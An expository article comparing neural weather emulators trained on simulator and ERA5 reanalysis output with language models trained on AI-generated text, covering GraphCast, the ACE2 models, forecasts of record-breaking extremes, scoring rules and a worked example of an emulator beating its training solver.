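# Weather emulators trained on simulator output as an analogy for AI trained on AI-generated data

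## Simulators, emulators and AI-generated data: what is being compared

A weather emulator is a neural network that forecasts the weather after training on data that a physics-based computer model helped to produce. Such networks are now in routine use, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own daily since 2025, according to its *Powering the AI weather revolution*. Developers of language models, the networks behind chatbots, do something similar when they train a new model on text that an existing model produced. In both fields, one system (the teacher) supplies training data for another (the student).

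Some weather emulators forecast more accurately than the physics-based models used to produce their training data, while language models repeatedly retrained on their own text can become less accurate and less varied. Comparing the two fields may help explain when a model can outperform the source of its training data, and how much real-world information it needs to do so.

### From equations to a record of past weather

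A simulator is a program that uses equations to compute how a system changes. Simulators of the atmosphere use the equations of fluid mechanics. Sylvie Malardel's *Weather forecasting models* (Encyclopedia of the Environment, 2025) describes three main ones. The equation of motion gives the acceleration of a parcel of air from pressure, gravity and the Earth's rotation, the energy equation gives the parcel's temperature, and a third equation tracks its mass.

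Nobody can solve these equations exactly, so the program approximates. It divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores one average value each of wind, temperature, pressure and humidity for every cell. It uses those values to compute the values a few minutes later, then repeats from the result. In Malardel's example, ECMWF's high-resolution model advances 7.5 minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

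Part of the error in such a forecast comes from the grid and the time step, and shrinks as both get finer. Another part comes from processes smaller than a grid cell. A single cumulus cloud hardly shows in a cell's average values, so modellers add parameterisations, which are statistical rules that estimate the combined effect of many small clouds and eddies on the cell. A rule that yields slightly too little cloud will do so day after day. This systematic error does not average out over many forecasts as a random error would.

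The simulator also needs a starting state, but instruments don't cover every cell. Data assimilation estimates the full state by correcting a recent forecast with new measurements. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* gives the example of a forecast that begins at 12:00. Forecasters take the six-hour forecast made at 06:00 and correct it with the 12:00 observations. They call the corrected state the analysis. ECMWF's *Assimilation methods* describes the correction as a weighted average, with weights that depend on the typical errors of the forecast and of the observations.

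Suppose the short forecast gives 10 °C for a town, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 13 °C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the best weights are proportional to one over the squared error, which gives one fifth to the forecast and four fifths to the thermometer. The analysis is then 12.4 °C, and its typical error is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of either the forecast or the thermometer.

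Real systems do this for millions of values together. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation describes the centre's method, 4D-Var, which repeatedly adjusts the starting conditions of a short forecast until the forecast agrees more closely with observations scattered over space and time, while keeping the adjustments consistent with physical laws. The centre receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues write in *From space to forecast* that without this constant correction, forecasts would soon be little better than a guess from local climate averages.

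The method's weakness is its assumption that errors average to zero. Suppose the simulator in the example runs 2 degrees too cold at that town every day. With the same weights, the analysis will be 0.4 degrees too cold every day, and in a valley with no thermometer it will be the full 2 degrees too cold. *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in real products, where the simulator's systematic errors pass into the result wherever observations are weak.

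A reanalysis is the product of rerunning data assimilation over past decades with one unchanging system. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis calls it "maps without gaps". *ERA5 reanalysis now available from 1940* (Hersbach, 2023) describes ERA5, the reanalysis that matters most here. It gives hourly global snapshots from 1940 onwards on a grid of about 31 km, all made with the forecasting system ECMWF was running in 2016. The share of real measurement in ERA5 varies a great deal. It contains no satellite data from before 1970 and no upper-air measurements from before the mid-1940s, and in those earliest years a cold bias of the simulator is visible in the lower stratosphere. ECMWF has begun producing a successor, ERA6, but ERA5 remains the default training set for most of the leading AI weather models.

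These models therefore learn only partly from a simulator. A network trained on ERA5 learns from simulator output corrected with instrument measurements, heavily over Europe in 2020 but hardly at all over the Southern Ocean in 1940.

### How an emulator learns

The training data consist of pairs of successive states: the atmosphere at one moment and the atmosphere, say, six hours later. The network receives the earlier state and predicts the later one, and an optimiser adjusts its internal weights to make the average error small. In the notation of Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, slightly simplified, training minimises

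$$L(\theta) = \text{average of } \lVert f_\theta(u_t) - u_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

where $u_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_{t+1}$ is the next state in the data, and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. No equation of fluid mechanics appears in this formula. Whatever physics the network acquires, it acquires from the pairs and from constraints that its designers build into its structure.

To forecast further ahead, the user feeds each prediction back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. With six-hour steps, a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps instead of 1,920, which is one reason emulators need so much less computation. Small errors can build up during a rollout because a network trained on single steps never receives its own slightly wrong output as input during training.

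Researchers use the word "emulator" for different things. Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, separate emulators that replicate a climate model from those that extend one, for instance by combining its output with observations. They note that a replica will also reproduce the original's biases. The distinction between replicating and extending is important to the question of whether a model can outperform the one that generated its training data.

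Observations can also reach an emulator after training. Most learned weather models still start each forecast from ECMWF's 4D-Var analysis, as Huang and colleagues point out, so each run begins with a new estimate of the atmosphere that has been corrected using observations.

### Teachers and students among language models

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A phone maker might have a large model in a data centre summarise a million messages, then train a model small enough for a phone on the summaries. In the simplest version, described in *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024), developers train the student to maximise the probability it gives to the teacher's answer to each prompt. The prompt corresponds to the current weather, and the answer to the weather six hours later. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026),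 researchers fine-tuned smaller student models on data generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pattern of results held when they replaced Gemini with an open model from another company.

In self-training, teacher and student are earlier and later versions of one model. For example, a mail provider can have its spam filter label new mail, then train the next version on the labels the filter is most confident in. *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, an example collected by the newsletter dblalock, describes a closer case, in which a language model repeatedly generates programming puzzles and trains on them.

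Recursive self-improvement is broader than either. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Engineers take the first step when they use a coding assistant to write the software that trains its successor, and the process becomes recursive if the successor does the same job better. The older system may act as a teacher by generating or grading training data. It may also contribute without affecting the data, such as through a faster training program or a better-designed experiment, and the analogy with emulators is much weaker in those cases.

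The table sets the two fields side by side. The mapping is an inference from two mostly separate literatures.

| | Weather | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | A simulator, usually corrected by observations; sometimes another emulator | A larger model, or an earlier version of the same one |
| Student | An emulator | A smaller model, or the next version |
| Data | Pairs of successive atmospheric states, mostly from ERA5 | Prompts with generated answers, or free-running generated text |
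| Source of grounding | Observations, inside the reanalysis and in the starting state of each forecast | Human-written text; verifiers such as unit tests and proof checkers |
| Yardstick | Later observations or analyses; for other physics problems, a more accurate simulator | Questions with known answers, human ratings, unseen human text |
| Number of generations | Usually one, occasionally two | One in distillation; several in self-training |

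Grounding, in the fourth row, is information about the real world or the true answer that the student gets from a source other than the teacher's own knowledge. The analogy is weakest in the fifth row, because a forecast can be checked against the weather that follows, while many prompts have no such check. *LLM See, LLM Do* treats the teacher's answer as a stand-in for an ideal answer that may be unobtainable or may not exist.

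Few authors draw the comparison themselves. *Long-Range Distillation* (Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It describes a weather "teacher" and "student", and its motivation comes from language models, which improve as developers enlarge both the model and its training set. Weather researchers had enlarged only the model, because the ERA5 record is limited, and the paper proposes using generated weather to enlarge the training set. Köhler, first author on *Neural Emulator Superiority*, also describes a "student-teacher relationship" between simulator and emulator in the dissertation *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026). But the dissertation emphasizes that emulators mostly train on synthetic data, whereas language models were first trained on text written by people. That contrast has weakened as generated text has become more common in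 language-model training.

### Two intuitions that conflict

According to Koehler and Thuerey, the conventional wisdom about emulators is that a network trained on an inaccurate simulator's output should at best match the simulator. The training formula seems to support this. If the simulator alone made the data, the error $L(\theta)$ reaches zero only when the network reproduces the simulator's output exactly, including its mistakes. Worries about AI-generated text rest on the same idea. *Position* (2025) cites a newspaper's comparison with inbreeding, but considers many experiments on model collapse unrealistic because they discard all earlier data after each round. The usual remedy, according to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is to keep real human data in the training set.

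Martin and colleagues note, however, that learned models now match or exceed the best physics-based models at medium-range forecasting. Google DeepMind's emulator GraphCast is a well-known example. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) start from the same surprising observation about generative models in general, that some outperform the experts they imitate. Koehler and Thuerey found that even networks trained only on data from a flawed simulator, with no observations, can outperform that simulator.

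The formula allows a student to become more accurate than its teacher, because it measures distance from the teacher rather than from the truth. The student's output must then differ from the teacher's in a way that brings it closer to the truth, and each case needs an explanation of what caused that.

### Four questions for each case

The teacher's random errors differ from example to example, and a student that fits many examples at once tends to average them away. A systematic error is in every example, so the student will normally learn it along with everything else. The exceptions that Koehler and Thuerey report depend on the error having a form that the network's structure can't easily represent.

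The student's advantage over the teacher may be a different structure, as in those experiments, or access to the answers of several teachers, when each teacher had only its own. It may also be more information, in which case calling the student a "copy" was misleading.

Cases also differ in the kind of grounding they use and where it enters. Observations in the training data change what the network learns, whereas correcting a forecast's starting state with observations improves that forecast without changing the network. For language models, a verifier that discards the teacher's wrong answers before training adds information that the raw output lacked, even if the teacher produced every word that remains.

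The last question, what the result was measured against, is the easiest to overlook. Köhler points out that a simulator can play several roles in one study, including source of the training data, reference for the scores, and baseline for comparison. If one simulator fills all three, it scores perfectly by construction and no emulator can outscore it. A milder form of the problem affects emulators that are both trained on ERA5 and scored against it, because the scores can't reveal errors that an emulator shares with ERA5.

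The benchmark by Huang and colleagues shows how much the answers can change the interpretation of a result. They trained generative networks on ERA5, gave them readings from some of 11,849 weather stations in the contiguous United States, and scored the output at other stations whose readings they had held back. On this fair test, the best network's error was 35.7% lower than ERA5's. But a classical assimilation method that corrected ERA5 with the same kind of readings reduced the error by 33.3%, so most of the network's gain probably came from the station readings. The network's own achievement was to do slightly better than the classical method without receiving the ERA5 map for the hour in question.

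## GraphCast and ACE2: emulators whose training data contain observations

Google DeepMind's GraphCast made it widely known that an emulator could forecast better than a physics-based model. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues describe a network that predicts the global weather six hours ahead from the present weather and the weather six hours earlier. Each prediction has 227 values for every point on a grid of about 28 km. They trained the network on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, first on single steps and then on rollouts of up to twelve steps, or three days. They compared it with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution operational model, which was then the leading system for producing a single best forecast. HRES needed about an hour for a ten-day forecast and GraphCast less than a minute.

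### The comparison with HRES

Lam and colleagues tested 69 combinations of variable and altitude at 20 lead times, from twelve hours to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets. They mainly scored forecasts by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and reference. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of the targets. Its error was roughly 7 to 14% smaller for the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, a standard summary of large-scale weather. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, which was given the least weight in training. With the two highest levels excluded, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets.

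Lam and colleagues scored GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analyses, the states from which later HRES forecasts start. If they had scored HRES against ERA5, every HRES forecast would have started with an error because the two sets of analyses differ. ERA5's analyses for 00:00 and 12:00 use measurements made up to nine hours later, while those for HRES use measurements made only up to three hours later. To match the two, Lam and colleagues started GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00, when both sets of analyses use measurements made up to three hours later.

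This is a reasonable way to treat the two models equally, but neither score measures how far a forecast is from the real atmosphere. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of the comparison because ERA5's rainfall has known biases. Their tropical cyclone test was more independent because it used a separate archive of storm tracks compiled from several sources, and GraphCast did better on that test too.

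Learned models have improved since then. GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on forecasts for 2020. GenCast outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at all lead times up to 15 days. The paper's own emulator, designed for climate and trained much less, performed 4 to 27% worse than the ECMWF ensemble at day five, depending on the variable.

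The result also holds for another weather service. Subich (2025), in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian Global Deterministic Analysis*, fine-tuned GraphCast on two and a half years of Canadian analyses. The tuned model beat Canada's operational forecast in the lower atmosphere at lead times of one to ten days.

### What GraphCast learned from

GraphCast was trained on ERA5, not on HRES forecasts, so it did not outperform its own teacher when it beat HRES. ERA5 was produced by running an older version of ECMWF's simulator and repeatedly correcting it with observations of the real weather. HRES is a newer version with a finer grid, but its forecasts run for ten days without further correction.

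A simplified formula shows what difference this makes. Let $x_t$ be the ERA5 state at step $t$, $M$ the simulator, and $d_t$ the correction that data assimilation adds. Then

$$x_{t+1} = M(x_t) + d_t.$$

A network trained to minimise squared error moves towards the average of the states that follow $x_t$ in the data:

$$f(x_t) \approx M(x_t) + \text{average of } d_t \text{ given } x_t.$$

The network learns the average correction for each kind of weather, which is zero if the simulator's errors are random but not if the simulator errs the same way each time. In the earlier example of the town, the simulator runs 2 degrees too cold and the thermometer gets four fifths of the weight. The average correction is 1.6 degrees, so a network trained on the analyses will be 0.4 degrees too cold instead of 2. In the valley with no thermometer, the analyses contain no correction, so the network learns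 the whole error.

ERA5 fits its simulator to observations in twelve-hour windows, so some six-hour steps in the data follow the simulator entirely. But GraphCast's three-day training rollouts cross several windows.

A fairer test would compare GraphCast with the simulator used to make ERA5. The public benchmark WeatherBench 2 includes forecasts from that simulator, the ERA5 version of ECMWF's model. Like GraphCast's forecasts, they start from ERA5 states and are scored against ERA5. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) compares them with forecasts from GraphCast and from the paper's own emulator, ACE2-ERA5. For five-day forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up, GraphCast was more accurate than the simulator, and its errors took about a day longer to grow as large.

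ACE2-ERA5 was about half a day behind the simulator in forecast skill, although it too had learned from ERA5. Watt-Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the gap between ACE2-ERA5 and GraphCast to differences in network architecture and in how the two models divide the atmosphere into layers. Observations in the training data make it possible for an emulator to improve on the simulator, but the network still has to be good enough to use them.

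Subich points out that ERA5's early years contain fewer observations, so a network trained on the full record may learn a blend of the real atmosphere and ECMWF's simulator running without correction from observations. Subich also fine-tuned GraphCast on ERA5 data from only July 2019 to December 2021, and its forecasts for later dates improved. Better observations may be part of the reason. Recent data may also have helped by showing GraphCast present conditions, since it receives no ocean temperatures and no information about the year.

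### One design, two teachers

The ACE2 models come closer to a controlled experiment, because Watt-Meyer and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, trained the same network design on two datasets. ACE2 steps the atmosphere forward six hours at a time on a grid of about 100 km, with sea surface temperature, sea ice and carbon dioxide as inputs. It is designed to simulate climate. No model can match the weather of a particular day years ahead, so its developers run it for decades and compare the averages.

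ACE2-ERA5 was trained on the reanalysis, and ACE2-SHiELD was trained on output from SHiELD, an atmospheric simulator developed at the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. The team ran a coarse version of SHiELD for the years 1940 to 2021, using observations only for the sea surface, sea ice and greenhouse gases. They did not correct the simulated atmosphere, and they made no special effort to tune this version to match observations.

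The comparison is not fully controlled. SHiELD supplied two runs, and so twice as much data as ERA5. The team also tuned the training settings on ERA5 and reused them for SHiELD.

Each emulator reproduced its own source well over the test decade, 2001 to 2010. One check measured how much rainfall changed per degree of warming in the central Pacific during El Niño. ACE2-ERA5's error was 0.46 mm a day and ACE2-SHiELD's was 0.48, while two runs of SHiELD itself differed by 0.54. In the published version of the paper (2025), Watt-Meyer and colleagues report that the two emulators had similar errors in near-surface temperature, but that ACE2-ERA5 had larger errors in rainfall and atmospheric water. They suggest that ERA5's moisture is harder to learn because of data assimilation and its finer original grid. ACE2-SHiELD was close to a perfect copy of SHiELD, since its ten-year averages typically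 differed from SHiELD's by only 1.1 to 1.5 times as much as the two SHiELD runs differed from each other.

McGibbon and colleagues report that ten-year averages from ACE2.5-ERA5, the successor to ACE2-ERA5, differ from ERA5 by 0.20 K in temperature and 0.34 mm a day in rainfall, compared with global average rainfall of about 3 mm a day. The temperature error is comparable to ACE2-ERA5's, and the rainfall error is 13% lower, so ACE2-ERA5's rainfall error is about 0.39 mm a day.

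We have to work out ACE2-SHiELD's error against the real climate indirectly, because Watt-Meyer and colleagues scored it only against SHiELD. Let $D$ be the RMSE between SHiELD and ERA5, and $e$ the RMSE between ACE2-SHiELD and SHiELD. RMSE behaves like a distance, so ACE2-SHiELD's error against ERA5 must lie between $D - e$ and $D + e$. If $e$ were a fifth of $D$, ACE2-SHiELD could be at most 20% closer to ERA5 than SHiELD is. Watt-Meyer and colleagues found $e$ much smaller than $D$ for every variable they compared, so ACE2-SHiELD inherited nearly all of SHiELD's error. ACE2-ERA5, which has the same design, is far closer to ERA5 than SHiELD is.

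The errors that ACE2-SHiELD inherits include SHiELD's temperatures over high mountains and polar ice, where SHiELD disagrees with ERA5 even though both have the same sea temperatures. SHiELD also produces too few tropical cyclones in the North Atlantic and lacks a coherent Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical rain that travels eastward from the Indian Ocean over several weeks. ACE2-ERA5 reproduces the oscillation. ACE2-SHiELD probably inherits both of these errors, though Watt-Meyer and colleagues did not test it for them, because it matches SHiELD closely and has no obvious source from which to learn what SHiELD lacks. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, say that a later emulator trained only on SHiELD output inherits the simulator's biases relative to observations.

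ERA5 also differs from the real climate. Observations hardly constrain its rainfall and radiation, and both have errors that ACE2-ERA5 will learn. On the coarse grid used for the comparison, SHiELD produces about 69% more tropical cyclones worldwide than ERA5 does, and Watt-Meyer and colleagues think SHiELD's number may be closer to the real one. ACE2-ERA5 produces 28% more than ERA5, which counts as an error relative to its training data but may also bring it closer to the real number.

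Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, had eight AI models trained on ERA5 data up to 2014 simulate the years 1979 to 2024 from observed sea temperatures. Most came closer to ERA5's average climate than GFDL-CM4, a conventional climate model, did. But the GFDL-CM4 run ended in 2014, so the comparison covered only years in the emulators' training data. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) gives average biases for five physics-based climate models and seven of the emulators, including ACE2.1-ERA5, a variant of ACE2-ERA5.

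| Average difference from ERA5 | Near-surface temperature (K) | Water vapour (mm) | Height of the 500 hPa pressure level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five physics-based models | +0.44 ± 1.40 | +1.11 ± 0.50 | −13.0 ± 22.2 |
| Seven emulators, training years | −0.02 ± 0.23 | +0.17 ± 0.12 | −1.5 ± 3.1 |
| Seven emulators, test years | −0.45 ± 0.39 | −0.04 ± 0.22 | −8.2 ± 2.6 |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, training years | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.4 |
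| ACE2.1-ERA5, test years | −0.60 | −0.29 | −11.0 |

The figures after ± show how much the models in a group differ from one another. The emulators lead by a wide margin in the years they trained on. In the test years, 2015 to 2024, the emulators were too cold on average by about as much as the physics-based models were too warm, although the emulators still agreed with one another much better. The test years were also the warmest. The rules of the comparison barred carbon dioxide as an input because a network can use its steady rise to identify the year, so the emulators had to infer recent warming mainly from the sea surface.

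### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Average scores reveal little about how well emulators forecast rare events, and the most dangerous weather is often weather that a place has not had before. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of such events in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each grid cell on land outside Antarctica, and for each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period on which most of the tested emulators had trained. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that exceeded those limits. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with neighbouring cells in the same heatwave counted separately.

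The AI models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, along with versions of the first two for operational use. Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had, as usual, lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three models beat it on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES beat every AI model at almost all lead times.

Zhang and colleagues present the size of the gap as curves, not as a single figure. The gap was widest in the first days of a forecast and narrowed after day five. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Their forecasts were nearly always too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if loosely capped near the most extreme value in each location's training data. HRES's error stayed almost constant for cold records and rose only mildly for heat and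 wind. The AI models also predicted too few records, and they tended to miss the same ones.

A test like this, which counts only extreme days, can be unfair because it favors a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated it on cases where the operational version of GraphCast and HRES had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate. It was also more accurate when they scored both kinds of model against ECMWF's operational analyses.

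Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the networks interpolate between past weather patterns, while the equations in HRES hold equally well at temperatures nobody has recorded. A network can learn the simulator's typical errors in weather like that of 1979 to 2017. Beyond that range, it has no corrections to average, as the earlier formula requires, and it lacks the simulator's equations.

However, an event with no precedent in one region may still resemble events from other regions in a network's training data. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

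ACE2-SHiELD has a comparable problem with combinations of inputs. According to Clark and colleagues, it predicts that land will cool when the whole sea surface warms and carbon dioxide stays fixed, which is physically wrong. Sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide had always risen together in its training data, so the network could not separate their effects. Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD again with carbon dioxide changing at random while the sea warmed steadily. A new emulator trained partly on those runs gave accurate results for a 4-degree warming of the sea, with about a quarter fewer training samples than ACE2-SHiELD. This is an advantage of training on a simulator, since researchers can generate data for conditions that have never occurred, while observations cover only one history of the atmosphere.

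An emulator can also reproduce extreme values if its training data contain enough of them. Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, trained a two-stage emulator on nine years of output from X-SHiELD, a 3 km version of SHiELD. The emulator's rainfall and winds matched the simulator's distribution up to the 99.9999th percentile, which only one value in a million exceeds. Those extremes were within the range of the training data, so the result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues.

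### Does the score favour smooth forecasts?

The claim that emulators beat physics-based models is also weaker because RMSE favours forecasts that average over possible outcomes. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two towns, each equally likely. A forecaster who picks one town is exactly right half the time and 10 mm wrong in both towns the other half, for an average squared error of 50. A forecaster who predicts 5 mm for both has a squared error of 25 every time, even though that outcome can't happen. Training on squared error pushes a network towards the second kind of forecast, whereas a simulator computes one possible course of events, which RMSE penalises.

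McGibbon and colleagues measured the smoothing in ACE2-ERA5 and found that its rainfall had only 36% of the fine-scale variation in ERA5. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that GraphCast's forecasts get blurrier at longer lead times. To check whether this explained GraphCast's advantage, they fitted a blurring filter to each model, chosen to minimize its error. GraphCast still had the lower error on 88.0% of the targets. This answers much of the objection, but a fixed filter can't sharpen the forecast on days when the outcome is nearly certain and blur it on days when it is uncertain, as a network can.

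Models trained on probabilistic scores give a better answer. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges a whole ensemble. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast and $y$ is what happened, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \text{average of } |X - y| \; - \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } |X - X'|,$$

and lower is better. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. In one of the two towns, an ensemble with half its members at 0 mm and half at 10 mm scores $5 - 2.5 = 2.5$. A smooth forecast of 5 mm has no spread, so it scores 5, twice as bad. The best expected score goes to the forecast whose probabilities are correct, and blurring no longer helps.

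ACE2.5-ERA5, the successor to ACE2-ERA5, is trained mainly on this score and keeps 86% of the fine-scale rainfall variation. Its individual forecasts are sharper than ACE2-ERA5's but less accurate by RMSE. At day five, the RMSE for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level is 63 m, against 40 m for ACE2-ERA5. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts lowers the error, to 37.5 m with nine members of the six-hourly version of ACE2.5-ERA5.

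When applied to each grid point separately, the score allows unrealistic small-scale noise. McGibbon and colleagues therefore added a term for spatial patterns, and without it the ten-year temperature error rose from 0.20 K to 0.94 K. *HiRO-ACE* (2025), an earlier study of the same approach, found that a probabilistic version of ACE2 had climate biases 30 to 80% smaller than the squared-error version when both were trained on output from the simulator X-SHiELD.

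The most direct reply to the objection is that GenCast, another learned model, beats ECMWF's ensemble on CRPS, a score that does not reward smoothing. Smoothing may still have enlarged GraphCast's margin over HRES.

Smoothing might also explain part of the failure on records. A forecast of the average outcome will fall short of an extreme one, even if the network can handle unfamiliar values. Two findings by Zhang and colleagues suggest that smoothing is not the only cause. The gap to HRES was widest at short lead times, when there is least uncertainty to average over, and it remained when they selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome. They expect probabilistic emulators to have similar trouble with records, because those models train on the same ERA5 history, but they did not test any.

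## Neural emulators that beat the solver that trained them

Koehler and Thuerey trained their networks only on output from a deliberately crude solver, a simulator for a single equation, without the help from observations that GraphCast and ACE2-ERA5 had. They then compared the networks and the crude solver with a much more accurate solver that was not used in training. The networks' gains over the crude solver are mostly modest and appear only under certain conditions, but the equations are simple enough that we can see where the gains come from.

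### The superiority ratio

To compare a student with its teacher, Koehler and Thuerey start the emulator, the crude solver and the accurate reference from the same state and run each for $t$ steps. The superiority ratio is

$$\xi_t = \frac{\text{average distance of the emulator from the reference after } t \text{ steps}}{\text{average distance of the training solver from the reference after } t \text{ steps}}.$$

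A perfect copy of the solver has a ratio of 1, and a ratio below 1 means the emulator is more accurate than the solver that trained it. The ratio depends on the starting states, the error measure and the number of steps, and the paper doesn't claim that any emulator is more accurate than its solver in every case.

A student can get below 1 in two ways. It may do better on states unlike those in its training data, and this gain can appear after a single step. The paper calls this state-space superiority. Or it may do no better on the first step but drift from the truth more slowly over a rollout, which the paper calls autoregressive superiority. This is possible because the student is trained to match the solver's single steps but tested on the result of many steps. Two models with almost the same error per step can end up far apart if one's errors build up and the other's partly cancel.

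### One wave and two adjustable numbers

The advection equation, $\partial_t u + c\,\partial_x u = 0$, describes something carried along at a constant speed $c$, such as dye in a steady stream. The pattern should move without changing shape. Koehler and Thuerey put it on a ring of length 1 with $N$ equally spaced points and define $\gamma_1 = -cN\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the time step. The size of $\gamma_1$ is the number of grid cells the pattern travels per step, and it is negative when the pattern moves right.

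Any pattern on the ring is a sum of waves, and the methods compared here treat each wave separately. In one step, a method multiplies each wave by a complex number called the multiplier. The multiplier's magnitude is the fraction of the wave's amplitude that survives, and its angle determines how far the wave moves. The relative mode $\phi$ is one over the wavelength in grid cells, so a wave 8 cells long has $\phi = 1/8$. The exact multiplier is $e^{2\pi i \gamma_1 \phi}$, whose magnitude is always 1.

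The teacher is an implicit solver. It computes each new value partly from the new value of the neighbour upstream, so it has to solve for all the points together:

$$(1-\gamma_1)\,u_j^{\text{new}} + \gamma_1\,u_{j-1}^{\text{new}} = u_j^{\text{old}}.$$

In a wave, the value one point upstream is $e^{-2\pi i\phi}$ times the value at the point itself. Substituting that gives the solver's multiplier:

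$$r(\phi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma_1+\gamma_1 e^{-2\pi i \phi}}.$$

This solver stays stable even with long time steps, which is why people use such methods, but it flattens waves that should keep their height.

The student has only two adjustable numbers, and it uses only old values:

$$u_j^{\text{new}} = \theta_0\,u_j^{\text{old}} + \theta_1\,u_{j-1}^{\text{old}}, \qquad q(\phi) = \theta_0 + \theta_1 e^{-2\pi i\phi}.$$

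Suppose every training example is a wave with the same relative mode $\psi$. The training error is then proportional to $|q(\psi)-r(\psi)|^2$. The fit can bring it all the way to zero, because one complex equation fixes two real numbers. With $s = \sin^2(\pi\psi)$ and $D = 1 - 4\gamma_1 s + 4\gamma_1^2 s$, the solution is

$$\theta_0 = \frac{1+\gamma_1-4\gamma_1 s}{D}, \qquad \theta_1 = \frac{-\gamma_1}{D}.$$

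With $\gamma_1 = -1$, the pattern should move exactly one cell per step. If the emulator is fitted to waves 8 cells long, then $s \approx 0.146$ and $D \approx 2.172$, so $\theta_0 \approx 0.270$ and $\theta_1 \approx 0.461$. The table lists the fraction of the amplitude that remains after one step. The correct value is 1 in every row, and $\xi$ compares the two shortfalls from 1.

| Wavelength in cells | Relative mode | Solver keeps | Emulator keeps | $\xi$ |
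|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/16 | 0.876 | 0.717 | 2.27 |
| 8 (training) | 1/8 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.447 | 0.534 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.191 | 1.21 |

At the training wavelength, the emulator reproduces the solver's error exactly and loses 32% of the wave. The solver's loss is close to zero for very long waves and grows quickly as they get shorter. The emulator's loss changes more slowly with wavelength, because two numbers can't reproduce the solver's curve. This makes the emulator more accurate than the solver for waves somewhat shorter than 8 cells, where it avoids the solver's extra damping. For longer waves it is less accurate, because it applies a large loss where the solver is nearly right. It even shrinks a completely flat field, which the solver leaves unchanged, to 73% of its value. At the shortest wavelengths, the emulator's two terms have opposite signs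 and partly cancel, so it is again less accurate than the solver. In this example, the emulator beats the solver only for wavelengths between about 2.8 and 8 cells.

The emulator also moves the four-cell wave more accurately. The wave should advance by 90 degrees, a quarter of its wavelength, but the emulator advances it by about 60 degrees and the solver by 27.

These gains may not last. After five steps, $\xi$ for the amplitude of the four-cell wave has risen from 0.84 to 0.97, because both methods have almost erased the wave. With faster movement, the emulator can even become less accurate than the solver. When $\gamma_1 = -3$ and the emulator is fitted to waves 100 cells long, its first step on a 20-cell wave is more accurate than the solver's, with $\xi \approx 0.65$. But that step makes the wave 21% too high instead of too low, the excess grows with each step, and by the third step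 the emulator is worse than the solver.

More varied training data can also remove the advantage. Koehler and Thuerey tested the two-parameter emulator on the wave that fits five times around the ring. When they trained it on only the longest wave, $\xi$ was 0.57. It rose to 0.81 with the five longest waves, 1.00 with the seven longest and 2.30 with the twenty longest. The solver distorts short waves most, and including them pulled the fit towards that distortion.

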